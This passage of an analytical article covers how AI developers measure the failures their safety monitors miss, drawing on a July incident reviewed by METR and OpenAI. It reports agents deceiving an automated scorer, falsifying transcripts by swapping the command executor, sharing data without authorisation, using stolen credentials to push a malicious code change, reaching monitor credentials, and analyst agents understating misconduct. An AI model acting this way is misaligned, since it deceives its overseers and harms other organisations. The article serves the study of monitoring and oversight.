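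Old logs can also show changes that an overall count would miss. Over one training run, the rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing on data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

OpenAI could learn this much because the models wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer. A similar review of a model that writes down less of its reasoning, such as GPT-6 Astra, would probably find fewer of the failures. This kind of review also requires complete logs, but many of METR's transcripts lacked small parts of an agent's activity, often because the agent's computing environment had been reset and the most recent records were lost.

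### When the agents deceive the auditor

The agents in the July attack believed the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. They eventually learned to replace part of the system that carries out their commands, so that an agent could appear to run one command while running another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST".

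METR used a classifier to search its transcripts for such falsified commands and found clear evidence in 96 transcripts, or about 7%. It then noticed several cases the classifier had missed, including one by the agent that had founded the main message board, so the 7% is a minimum. All the falsified commands METR found were small, obvious tests. It saw no sign of anything more ambitious, but it points out that successful tampering might by design leave no trace in a transcript.

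OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered outputs in the transcripts. The two statements may refer to different runs or different records, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. METR found no reasoning about tricking human investigators, but the falsified records could still have misled them. A developer may also lose control of the monitor. According to Axios, agents that broke into OpenAI's internal systems could read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials for the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool.

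METR's investigators also had to analyse more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the reading to agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. This model had itself taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The analyst agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with an innocent-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked another analyst agent to review the case, it replied that the first may have *overstated* how concerning the behaviour was.

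METR has no specific evidence that any AI analyst lied, but is not confident that it would have noticed. A second reading by the same model is about the weakest check available, because it is likely to repeat the first reading's errors. METR notes that without AI analysts it could not have done a comparable investigation in the time it had.

Deception affects the four methods in different ways:

| Method | Main assumption | What it can still do if the auditor is deceived |
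|---|---|---|
| Planting known failures | Planted failures are as easy to catch as real ones | Measure coverage of the planted failures, since the developer already knows the right answer |
| Auditing a random sample | The auditor recognises every failure in the sample | Prove some misses, but a clean sample sets no upper limit |
| Comparing two monitors | Their misses are unrelated | Estimate only the failures that at least one monitor could have caught |
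| Reviewing old logs | The new monitor finds what the old one missed, and the logs are intact | Prove some misses and lower the estimate of past coverage |

Planting is therefore the most reliable method, although its result may not apply to real failures. A developer can also use planted failures to test the auditor. If the developer mixes 50 disguised failures into a sample of unflagged cases and the auditor finds 30, the auditor recognises about 60% of failures of that type, and the developer can adjust the audit's result accordingly. The remaining uncertainty is about types of failure that nobody has thought to plant.

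### What developers ask of their monitors

Since July, OpenAI has begun using *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the company's September proposal to apply them to training new models. He is not sure the proposal would be enough, but thinks fully implementing it would be a huge improvement on current practice.

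OpenAI describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. It relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it has the least evidence that the model is aligned. This is sensible, but the model also changes fastest during training, so an estimate of a monitor's coverage from one week may not hold the next. OpenAI does evaluate monitorability during training as well as before deployment, which should reveal some changes in coverage.

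The sandbox and the monitor may also fail together. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of escaping its sandbox on each attempt, and the monitor misses 10% of ordinary failures. Multiplying the two gives one undetected escape in 1,000 attempts, but this assumes that escapes are no harder to detect than other failures. In July, agents on the same message board worked on both getting past security controls and falsifying their transcripts. If the monitor missed half of the escapes by such agents, the rate would be one in 200.

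OpenAI now monitors far more activity than it did before the attack. Help Net Security reports that monitoring is now required for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. By November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment with tools. The wider coverage removes the most obvious cause of the July miss, which was that the chain-of-thought monitor was not reading those runs.

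OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces and gives them 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. These limits address the slow human response in June and July, but they apply only once a concern surfaces, so they don't help with failures that the monitor misses. OpenAI says the protections as a whole must be sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, a standard that relies on judgement rather than an acceptable failure rate.

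Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview comes closer to giving a figure for coverage, since it includes detection rates for reward hacks. But those rates cover only one kind of failure in training, and a reward hack is much less serious than an attack on another company. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It could set common rules for reporting coverage.

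A developer that sets an explicit target can work out how much evidence it still needs. If a company expects its agents to attempt 100 serious escapes a year and will accept missing one, it needs monitors with 99% coverage. To show that it has this, as in the earlier budget, it would have to catch 299 realistic planted escapes without a miss, and repeat the test after retraining.
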